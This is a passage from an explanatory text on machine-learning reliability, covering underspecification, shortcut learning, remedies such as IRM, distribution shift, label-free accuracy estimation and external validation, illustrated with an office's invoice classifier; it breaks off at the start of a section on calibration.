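Even if the office has corrected every label, removed every duplicate and run a sound test, its training pages don't determine the model, because many different rules give the right answer on all of them. The rule it gets also depends on the *architecture* (the type of formula), the training algorithm and the *random seed* (a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the pages). Two such rules can agree on almost every ordinary page but differ on pages that are rare or absent in the data.

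### Why examples don't settle the rule

If 20 yes-or-no features describe a page, such as whether it has a table or a signature, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of page. If the 8,000 training pages are all of different kinds, the other 1,040,576 kinds have no label, and 2^1,040,576 rules agree with every label the office has. For any unlabelled kind, exactly half of those rules give the label "invoice". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result by the same count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* possible inputs, *m* known answers and *k* possible answers, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data, and exactly 1/*k* of them give each possible answer to a new input.

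*No-free-lunch* theorems build on this kind of counting. The best known, by Wolpert (1996), states that every learning algorithm has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen cases when all possible yes-or-no problems are weighted equally. An algorithm can beat guessing only on some problems, and only because it favours certain rules before it has any data, a preference called its *inductive bias*.

The usual reply to the no free lunch theorem is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. Almost every randomly chosen set of labels needs a long program, but real data sets compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed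 for. When the researchers rearranged tables of flight delays and advertising clicks into pictures, networks built for photographs still fitted the correct labels better than random labels.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that learning works in practice, but argue that past success alone can't justify an inductive bias, because the next problem is another unseen case and the same counting argument applies to it. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise calls the preference for simplicity a substantive assumption about which models are good.

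The office doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because a test on held-out pages requires no assumption about simplicity. However, the result applies only to the population those pages came from. For other pages, a preference for simple rules may not be enough to pick out the right one. "Invoices have a column of prices" and "invoices have a PAID stamp" are both simple, and both may fit the office's archive.

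### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic with perfect data and the correct formula. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and *D* is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 per day and *D* is 2 days. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

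Classifiers with the same accuracy can also disagree on individual pages. If two models are each 95% accurate on 1,000 pages, each gets 50 wrong. They can't disagree on a page that both get right, so they disagree on at most 100 pages, or 10%. This happens if they never get the same page wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 95 pages, and if they make the same 50 errors, they don't disagree on any.

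The random seed may determine whether a supplier's invoice reaches the accounts desk if that invoice is among the disputed pages. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calls such conflicts between models of nearly equal accuracy *predictive multiplicity*, and cites evidence that measured fairness between groups also varies substantially between training runs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that replacing a model with an equally accurate one can also disrupt whatever an organisation has built around the first model's answers.

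To measure how much depends on the seed, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from the same starting point. They gave all the copies *stress tests*, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out test doesn't cover. These included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and ImageNet photographs with strong artificial damage.

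| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

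The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the ordinary test. Ordinary test accuracy was little help in choosing a good copy, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy on the damaged photographs. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because models that are usually wrong have more ways to disagree.

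The medical results are less dramatic but closer to a real decision. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The smaller number of images from that camera type did not explain the difference. Two copies were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one. In a similar test of ten skin-disease models, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. For one skin type, the greater variation was probably not due to chance, but D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

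These findings are evidence against relying on a model just because its data are good. All the copies of a model were trained on the same data and scored nearly the same, but they still behaved differently.

Even small models that perform similarly in tests can give systematically different answers. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of air-quality sensors. On readings from a later period, the two had similar average error and calibration, and added noise harmed them about equally. Yet the gap between their answers changed systematically with the true temperature. This matters if a scientist treats the output as a measurement, because the reading then depends on which model was installed. The example is weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds, since the two models had different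 inputs by design. Žliobaitė accepts that such models may still be good enough for prediction.

### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a model's parameters to use any pattern that reduces the gap between scores and labels, whether or not the pattern has a dependable link to the task. One of the two kinds of shortcut that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish carries information that the proper features lack, so the most accurate model on the collected data has to use it. Their example is the ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. More data from the same clinics would only strengthen the link between the ink and the label.

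In other cases the proper features are sufficient, but the shortcut works equally well on the collected data, and how much a model uses it depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a language model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

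*SHORTKIT-ML*, which introduces software for detecting shortcuts, mentions chest X-ray models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. A drain treats that condition, so a model that relies on drains will do well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed but may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for shortcuts without guessing in advance what they were. They used 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest collection and trained models to recognise five conditions. Some models trained on full images, some on images with the lungs hidden, and some on the lungs alone. When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the AUC for pneumonia, a lung infection, was still 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60.

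Models trained on full images did better on all five conditions when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. Some of this may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart lies outside the outline of the lungs and fluid around the lungs can show at their edges. Cut-out images also look unlike anything in the training set, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. These explanations are less convincing for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs themselves. The test gives a hospital good reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the feature the models used.

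A model can pass this test and still rely on a shortcut, as the same team found with eye images. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from structures in the optic disc. With the disc hidden, the models did little better than guessing, as they should. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in images of only one class, a model trained on discs alone separated the two classes perfectly. It was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma.

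### Four ways to look

The office can begin by retraining its model with several random seeds and comparing the copies on unusual pages. It can record how much their accuracy varies and list the pages on which they disagree, which are a sensible place to start a manual check. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes *pairwise disagreement*, the average disagreement between pairs of good models on one case, and notes that it may indicate a difficult case.

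A few training runs may miss a problem. If one seed in five gives a model that fails on handwritten invoices, five runs will miss the failure about one time in three, and ten runs about one time in nine. Comparing seeds evaluates the training procedure, so the model that the office installs also needs its own stress tests. The spread between seeds also matters when choosing between types of model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that this spread increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

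Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out a shortcut, because every copy may have learned the same one. Scoring subgroups separately can reveal it if the shortcut fails in one of them. Testers need to record the relevant feature for each case and have enough cases in each group. If 50 of the office's 1,000 test pages are handwritten and the model gets all 50 right, its error rate on handwriting could still be as high as 5.8% by the exact bound. To check whether a difference between groups is more than chance, testers can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

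A more direct test is to remove the suspect feature or swap it between classes. The office could erase the PAID stamp from invoices and paste it onto letters, then count how many answers change. Erasing the identification codes from RVL-CDIP's test pages lowered one public model's score by 11 points. If no feature is suspected yet, heat maps can help find one by marking the parts of an image that most affect the output. A third approach generates realistic versions of an image with one feature changed, as the tool *RoentMod* does for chest X-rays.

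In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used generated images to test 15 large models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, a model given a sunny scene with an umbrella answers that it is raining. The researchers found 124 such shortcuts among the errors of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and confirmed each using matched pictures with and without the misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of those about generated pictures with the misleading feature. These figures don't show how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use, because the team kept only cases in which the feature greatly reduced at least one model's accuracy.

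Removing a feature can also make an image harder to interpret for other reasons. A control model that never trained on the data, like those Larson and Leach used, helps to separate this effect from reliance on a shortcut, because it can't have learned the shortcut from those data. If erasing a feature lowers the trained model's score but not the control's, the trained model probably relied on that feature. If both scores fall equally, the edit may just have made the images harder to interpret. The control must be able to do the task reasonably well, or its score will have little room to fall.

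### Remedies and what they need to know

The simplest remedy is to collect cases where the link does not hold, such as letters with a PAID stamp and invoices without one. If these are too rare, developers can give them more weight or change the training objective.

| Remedy | How it works | What developers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Gives each combination of label and suspect feature equal weight | The suspect feature, recorded for each training case |
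| Worst-group training (Group DRO) | Minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error | Every group that matters, and the group of each training case |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Trains once, then gives more weight to the cases the first model got wrong | No groups for training, but usually groups in the validation set for choosing settings |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Penalises reliance on patterns whose strength varies between data sources | Which source each case came from, with sources that differ in the shortcut's strength |

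IRM needs the most explanation. Suppose a stamp predicts the label correctly 70% of the time in Leeds and 90% of the time in Cardiff, while a column of prices works equally well in both. Ordinary training pools the pages and uses both features. IRM keeps the two sources, or *environments*, separate and minimises

Σ over environments *e* of [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of *R*ₑ(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)² ],

where Φ is the model's output before it becomes a probability, *R*ₑ is its average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a multiplier that makes the output more or less confident. If the stamp deserves more confidence in Cardiff than in Leeds, no single level of confidence suits both, so at least one slope differs from zero and adds a penalty. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

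Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They introduced shortcuts in three ways, including inserting words and biasing the selection of texts. The shortcuts were useful in both training environments, but more so in one than the other, and they reversed them in the final test. Across the nine combinations of text type and shortcut, IRM lowered accuracy on familiar data by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut was reversed. In the best case, with film plots, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.0% on familiar data and rose from 14.7% to 72.8% on reversed data.

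By these figures, IRM improves overall accuracy only if the shortcut is reversed in more than a minimum share of the cases met in use. That minimum ranges from about 4% to 36% across the nine combinations. Real shortcuts may fade instead of reversing completely, which would reduce the gain from IRM.

The researchers gave IRM favourable conditions by building the environments to expose the shortcut. If the shortcut had been equally strong in both environments, IRM would have worked no better than ordinary training. They also trained only the last layer of a small language model. In a less artificial test, they used biographies in which gender predicted profession, then reversed that link for the final test. IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. When the shortcut was an actor's name in film reviews, a mild penalty raised accuracy on the final test by only 0.6 points. A strong penalty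 greatly reduced the influence of the names but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Training on counterexamples can also reduce a model's performance on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on generated pictures with misleading features. This raised its accuracy from 35% to 78% on shortcuts it had not trained on, but its overall performance on ordinary questions fell by 14 points.

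Critics doubt that such methods help much outside purpose-built tests. Grunenwald and colleagues cite two large comparisons from 2021. WILDS, which used naturally occurring shifts, found that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were similarly sceptical.

A newer comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the critics. Without information about which groups mattered, ordinary training was 93.3% accurate for the worst-off group in records of heart patients, compared with 89.9% for IRM, 86.1% for resampling to balance the classes and 67.2% for JTT. On intensive-care records, JTT tied with ordinary training at 72.1%, and the other two did worse.

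On chest X-rays, however, retraining the last layer with balanced classes raised accuracy for the worst group from 41.7% under ordinary training to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.3%. Knowing the groups also made a large difference. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training reached 69.1% accuracy for the worst group. JTT reached 71.2% without knowledge of the groups and 86.7% when developers could use them to choose its settings.

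Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that worst-group training gives developers no direct control over a group they leave out, and can increase that group's error. On a set of online comments, though, training that protected one identity group at a time raised accuracy for the worst-performing group overall from 48% to between 63% and 67%. The office could still protect handwritten invoices and get a model that does worse on faded carbon copies, if nobody listed those as a group.

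## Testing under the conditions of use

Even with sound data, a separate test set and no shortcuts, an accuracy figure describes only the population that supplied the test pages. Suppose a model labels 95% of clean scans correctly but only 70% of faint ones, such as faxes and carbon copies. In Leeds, where 90% of the post is clean, its accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

In Cardiff, where half the post is faint, the same model's accuracy is

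0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

Test sets often contain too few hard cases because of how people collect data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who builds a set of handwritten characters and throws away the illegible ones, although some characters are more likely than others to be written unclearly.

### Reweighting the test

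The office can work out the Cardiff figure without labelling any Cardiff pages, using only the Leeds test results and the share of Cardiff's post that is faint. It weights each test page by the share of pages of that kind, faint or not, in Cardiff's post divided by their share in the Leeds test.

| | Clean | Faint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the Leeds test | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labelled correctly | 855 | 70 | 925 |
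| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Correct after weighting | 475 | 350 | 825 |

This is *importance weighting*. In general, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) · [1 if the model is right on page *i*, otherwise 0], with *w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*),

where *p*_old and *p*_new are how common an input is in each population.

The estimate is less precise than the original test's, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way instead of about 1.6, because the 100 faint pages now determine half of the result. If the Leeds test had contained no faint pages, weighting could not have made up for their absence. Scanned images also don't fall into just two kinds, and estimating how common each possible image is in two populations is very hard. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions that one can instead weight broad groups of cases chosen because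 they affect the model's errors.

Reweighting fails if the correct labels have changed. Suppose 20% of faint pages are payment reminders, which the model labels "letter". That label is correct in Leeds, but the Cardiff accounts desk treats reminders as invoices. The model's accuracy on faint pages in Cardiff is then 50% instead of 70%, and its overall accuracy there is 72.5%. The reweighted estimate is still 82.5%, because it relies on the Leeds labels. It would also be too high if Cardiff's faint pages were fainter than those in Leeds.

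### A bound on error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that allows for changes in both the inputs and the right answers. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½*d* + λ.

- The *old error* is the model's error rate in the population it was trained on. The office can estimate it from labelled test pages.
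- The *divergence*, *d*, measures how different the two populations are for this type of model. Take any two rules of that type and find how often they disagree on old pages and how often on new ones. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. Estimating it takes no labels.
- The *joint error*, λ, is the lowest total that any single rule of that type can achieve when its error rates in the two populations are added together. It can't be measured without labels from the new population.

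To estimate *d*, the office mixes equal numbers of old and new pages and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, *d* is about 2(1 − 2*e*). The formula is approximate because the theory requires the best possible classifier of a particular kind, which is usually infeasible to compute. If the old error is 5% and the classifier is wrong 45% of the time, ½*d* is 10%, so the bound is 15% plus λ.

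The bound can be far too cautious. If Cardiff's scanner makes every page slightly greyer, a classifier may separate the two sets perfectly. Then ½*d* is 100% and the bound is useless, even if the model is just as accurate on grey pages.

The reminders show what λ adds to the bound. Suppose they make up 10% of the post in both cities and the pages are otherwise alike, so *d* is zero. Any rule that labels the reminders correctly in Leeds gets them wrong in Cardiff, so λ is at least 10%. If some rule gets everything else right, λ is exactly 10%. For a model with a 5% error rate in Leeds, the bound for Cardiff is then 15%. The model's error rate in Cardiff will reach 15% if it labels all the reminders correctly in Leeds.

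*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that λ, which researchers often assume is tiny, can become substantial when developers train a network to represent old and new inputs in the same way. This training reduces *d*, but it may also discard information the network needs to answer correctly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that making the two populations look alike may not be enough if no single rule works well for both.

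### How much accuracy models lose

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of evidence on real shifts. It contains ten data sets, including tissue slides from several hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras and satellite images from different years and regions. In all ten, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the new population than on the old one, and training methods designed for distribution shift didn't close the gap. For example, a model that classified land use in satellite images was tested on images from later years. It was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both regions.

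These results do not show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which accuracy dropped. The researchers also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as recognising objects on the road in different places and judging the tone of reviews written by new users.

More recent results are also mixed. In the RVL-CDIP audit, image-only models lost far more accuracy on documents from other sources than some models that also used the text did. The loss depends on the model as well as on the shift in the data, so an office can't assume its own loss will match one reported in another study.

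### When old and new scores rise together

Across many models, though, old and new scores are often closely related. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, and 98.4% for satellite images. Accuracy was often well below its old level on the new data, but models that scored better on the old data usually scored better on the new data too.

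When Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of one training set, more data of the same kind raised accuracy on both the old and new tests, but the models stayed on the same line. Models with the same accuracy on the old test still had the same accuracy on the new one, however much data they had trained on. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large data sets guarantees accurate performance in use.

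The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for photographs with some kinds of artificial noise and for tissue slides from a hospital not represented in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. For wildlife photographs, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

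Shortcuts should break the pattern, because a model that relies on one gains accuracy where the shortcut works and loses it where the shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is so common because the shortcuts still work in most tests. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed the line, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. They suggest building tests around events that changed the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

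Averages can also hide the exceptions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of new cases on which models did worse the more accurate they had been on the old data. Some of these groups made up more than half of the new data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high. For example, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

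A search for exceptions will find some by chance. The researchers tried to separate real failures from cases that are just hard, and they report that the groups they found have recognisable content. But the 75% is the most extreme result of a search, so it isn't evidence of a typical loss.

Wrong training labels can even reverse the relationship between accuracy on the old test and accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with coloured digits and satellite images in which some training labels were wrong and the data contained a shortcut. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the old test also did better on new data, but when many were wrong, those models did worse on new data. The relationship stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Correcting labels can therefore make an old test a better guide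 to which model will do best elsewhere.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The line helps to choose a model, but finding its position normally requires labels from the new population. These may be expensive or slow to obtain, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases.

One approach, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formula. Suppose the model is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled validation pages from Leeds.

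1. Find the confidence level that exactly 950 of those pages exceed, say 0.62.
2. Run the model on 1,000 unlabelled pages from Cardiff and count how many exceed 0.62.
3. If 870 do, estimate the accuracy in Cardiff at 87%.

A simpler method, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the old accuracy. If the old accuracy was 95% and average confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.90, the estimated new accuracy is 89%. Both methods assume that the model becomes less confident when it is wrong more often. Deng and colleagues warn that a model can also become wrongly confident, giving most of the new cases the same few answers, so they favour measures that also account for the variety of answers.

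Another approach compares several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy on old and new data follows a line, so does the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains that the two lines have the same slope and intercept. The office could train several networks, measure how often each pair agrees on Leeds pages and on Cardiff pages, and fit a line to the results. The line then converts a network's known Leeds accuracy into an estimate of its Cardiff accuracy. But networks that learn the same shortcut agree on the same wrong answers. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Curve*, agreement was higher than accuracy when the data contained a shortcut, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high.

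A third approach looks for a worst case by training a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the first model on old data and disagree with it as often as possible on new data. If the true answers are at least as favourable to the first model as the critic's are, its error rate can have risen by no more than the increase in disagreement from old data to new. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) improve an earlier version of this method, Dis², by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on new cases that closely resemble old ones. They tested the methods on ten image data sets and one set of online comments. In this table, an estimate counts as safe if it is no higher than the true accuracy.

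| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Safe estimates | Average excess when not safe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% | 12.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

ATC is closest on average, but 71% of its estimates are too high. The critic methods have a larger average error but are more useful for assurance because they rarely overestimate the model's accuracy. They still depend on an assumption about λ. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that calculating λ requires labels from the new population, so they set it to zero by assuming that the right answers are the same in both populations. The table also omits networks trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, for which only 75% of the Dis² estimates and 73% of the ODD estimates were safe.

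### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods use information from outside the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that a model's biases affect its confidence as well as its answers. They combine its predictions with those of a general-purpose image model and use the result in place of the missing labels. The average error of the estimate was 6.53 points with one image model and 7.32 with another, compared with 6.72 for the best older method, so the gain is small and depends on the choice of image model.

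*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an evaluator that uses the past results of many models to learn how changes in the data relate to accuracy. The evaluator needs some labelled data from a new model's work before it can make estimates for that model. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects the model's confidence separately for each class, because a single correction can be badly wrong for rare classes. The method also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as AUC.

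*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate in changing surroundings by comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of answers in its training data. Most of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rates. That may be accurate enough to detect a serious failure, but it could not support a claim that the error rate is at most 7%.

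### Where the estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 models. For each data set, it used *rank correlation* to measure how well each method's scores ranked the models by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. A method counted as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. The table shows six of the data sets.

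| Data set | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected again | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men, whom the models rarely saw | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
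| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 data sets and ATC on 19. Most methods worked on artificially damaged photographs, the main test in earlier studies, but did much worse on many natural shifts. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the model with the best agreement score would tend to be one of the less accurate ones.

CelebA, CheXpert and Waterbirds (bird photographs with misleading backgrounds) all contain strong shortcuts, and at most one method was effective on each. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to use sex as a sign of hair colour and confidently label blond men as not blond. High confidence normally indicates high accuracy, but here the shortcut produces both the confidence and the errors.

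To check that the shortcuts were responsible, Yu and colleagues split another data set into seven groups without strong shortcuts. The average correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every group, so testing on a narrow group doesn't by itself make the methods fail. The benchmark also has a limit, because a method can rank models correctly even when its estimates are far from their actual accuracy.

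### Two worlds with the same unlabelled pages

Better methods can't remove the problem completely. Suppose 20% of the pages in Cardiff's post are payment reminders, which should be labelled "letter" in one case and "invoice" in another, with everything else the same. The office has labelled pages from Leeds and any number of unlabelled pages from Cardiff. These are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only them must give the same accuracy estimate. But if the model labels every reminder "letter", its actual accuracy is 20 points lower when reminders are invoices, so the estimate is wrong by at least 10 points in one of the cases.

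*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a proof about models that return a set of plausible answers for each case. The proof constructs two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new inputs. In one world, a certain answer is also correct for an extra group of inputs. A method that has to be reliable in both worlds must include that answer for the extra group, which makes its sets larger than necessary in the world where the answer is wrong. Adding unlabelled data or letting the method make random choices does not help.

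The proof applies when the right answers can change in any way. Han and colleagues stress that a guarantee is still possible under an assumption that connects the two populations. Three such assumptions are common.

- Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, the office can reweight its old test.
- Under label shift, where only the share of invoices changes, the office can work out the new share from the model's output. Suppose the model marks 90% of invoices and 5% of letters as invoices. If it marks 64.5% of the new post as invoices, their true share *p* satisfies 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.645, so *p* is 70%. The new accuracy is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% = 91.5%.
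- Under limited change, the office assumes a maximum for how far the new population can differ from the old one. If the right answer has changed for at most 3% of pages, an estimate that ignores those changes is off by at most 3 points for that reason.

Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove label shift, for example if the new post contains a kind of page that was never in the old post. But they can't confirm that the right answers are unchanged. Confirming that requires either knowledge of how the accounts desk works or some new labels. A clerk who checks ten reminders with the Cardiff desk will find out which version of Cardiff this is, which even a million unlabelled reminders would not show.

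### Designing an external validation

*External validation* is an organised way of collecting those labels by testing a finished model on cases from a place, time or source that did not supply its training data. The choice of cases depends on where the model is claimed to work. Koh and colleagues distinguish between moving a model to new places and using it in familiar places whose proportions have changed. If the office will use the model only in Leeds and Cardiff, it can test in both and weight the results by the amount of post each receives. If it wants to sell the model to other companies, it needs to test it at companies that resemble the future customers. Ideally it would pick these at random from a list, because companies that volunteer may have unusually tidy records.

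The number of sites limits the claim as much as the number of pages does. If a model passes at five randomly chosen sites, it could still fail at up to 45% of all sites (exact bound, 95% confidence). Passing at ten sites lowers this bound to 26%, and passing at 59 lowers it to just under 5%. Few studies can include that many, so developers usually choose sites that differ in ways they expect to matter, such as equipment or how common the condition is. Choosing sites this way is good for finding failures, but it doesn't support a statistical claim about all sites.

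The test period should begin after the last training case and, if the conditions of use change with the seasons, cover a full year. The testers should take every case in that period or a random sample, and the developers should finalize the model and its threshold beforehand. If each site will tune the model on its own records, as many hospitals do with the Epic sepsis model, the test should include that tuning, and the test cases must be later than the records used for it.

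Measuring an accuracy of about 82.5% to within 5 percentage points at one site takes about 222 randomly chosen labelled pages, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,387. A hospital where 3.3% of patients develop sepsis needs about 3,000 stays to measure sensitivity on 100 sepsis cases. If the hard cases are rare but easy to recognise, testers can label extra ones and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. In Leeds, a random sample of 200 pages would contain only about 20 faint ones, but the office could instead choose 100 faint pages and 100 others.

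A claim that must hold at every site at once needs more labeled cases per site. To claim at most 1% error with 95% confidence, a single site needs 299 cases without an error, while ten sites need 528 each. Han and colleagues study a problem in which each class has its own threshold. The number of labels needed per class also grows slowly with the number of classes, but halving the tolerated error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

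A useful report of the validation includes:

- the sites, dates and equipment, with the number of cases excluded and the reasons;
- who labelled the cases, which definition they used and how often they agreed;
- the model version, its threshold and any local tuning;
- the result at each site, with its confidence interval, next to the result on the old population;
- the results for the groups named in the claim, including the worst one;
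- whether each part of the claim passed or failed.

A lower score at a new site may mean that the model has learned a pattern that holds only at the old site, or that the new cases are harder for any model. If there are enough labels, the developers can train a second model on some of the new site's cases and test both models on the rest. If the second model does much better, training on data from the new site should help. If it does no better, the cases themselves may be harder. In an office that scans documents, for example, the pages may be too faint for either model to read, and a better scanner might help more than new training data.

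## Attaching confidence to single predictions and declining doubtful ones

An external validation might show that the office's model is right on 82.5% of pages in Cardiff, but a clerk checking one page wants to know whether to trust the answer for that page. The model attaches a probability to each answer, though ordinary training does not guarantee that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The office can test and adjust those probabilities, replace single answers with sets of plausible ones, or pass the most doubtful pages to a person.

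### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To check this, the office groups its 1,000 test pages by the model's confidence in its answer.

| Confidence | Pages | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
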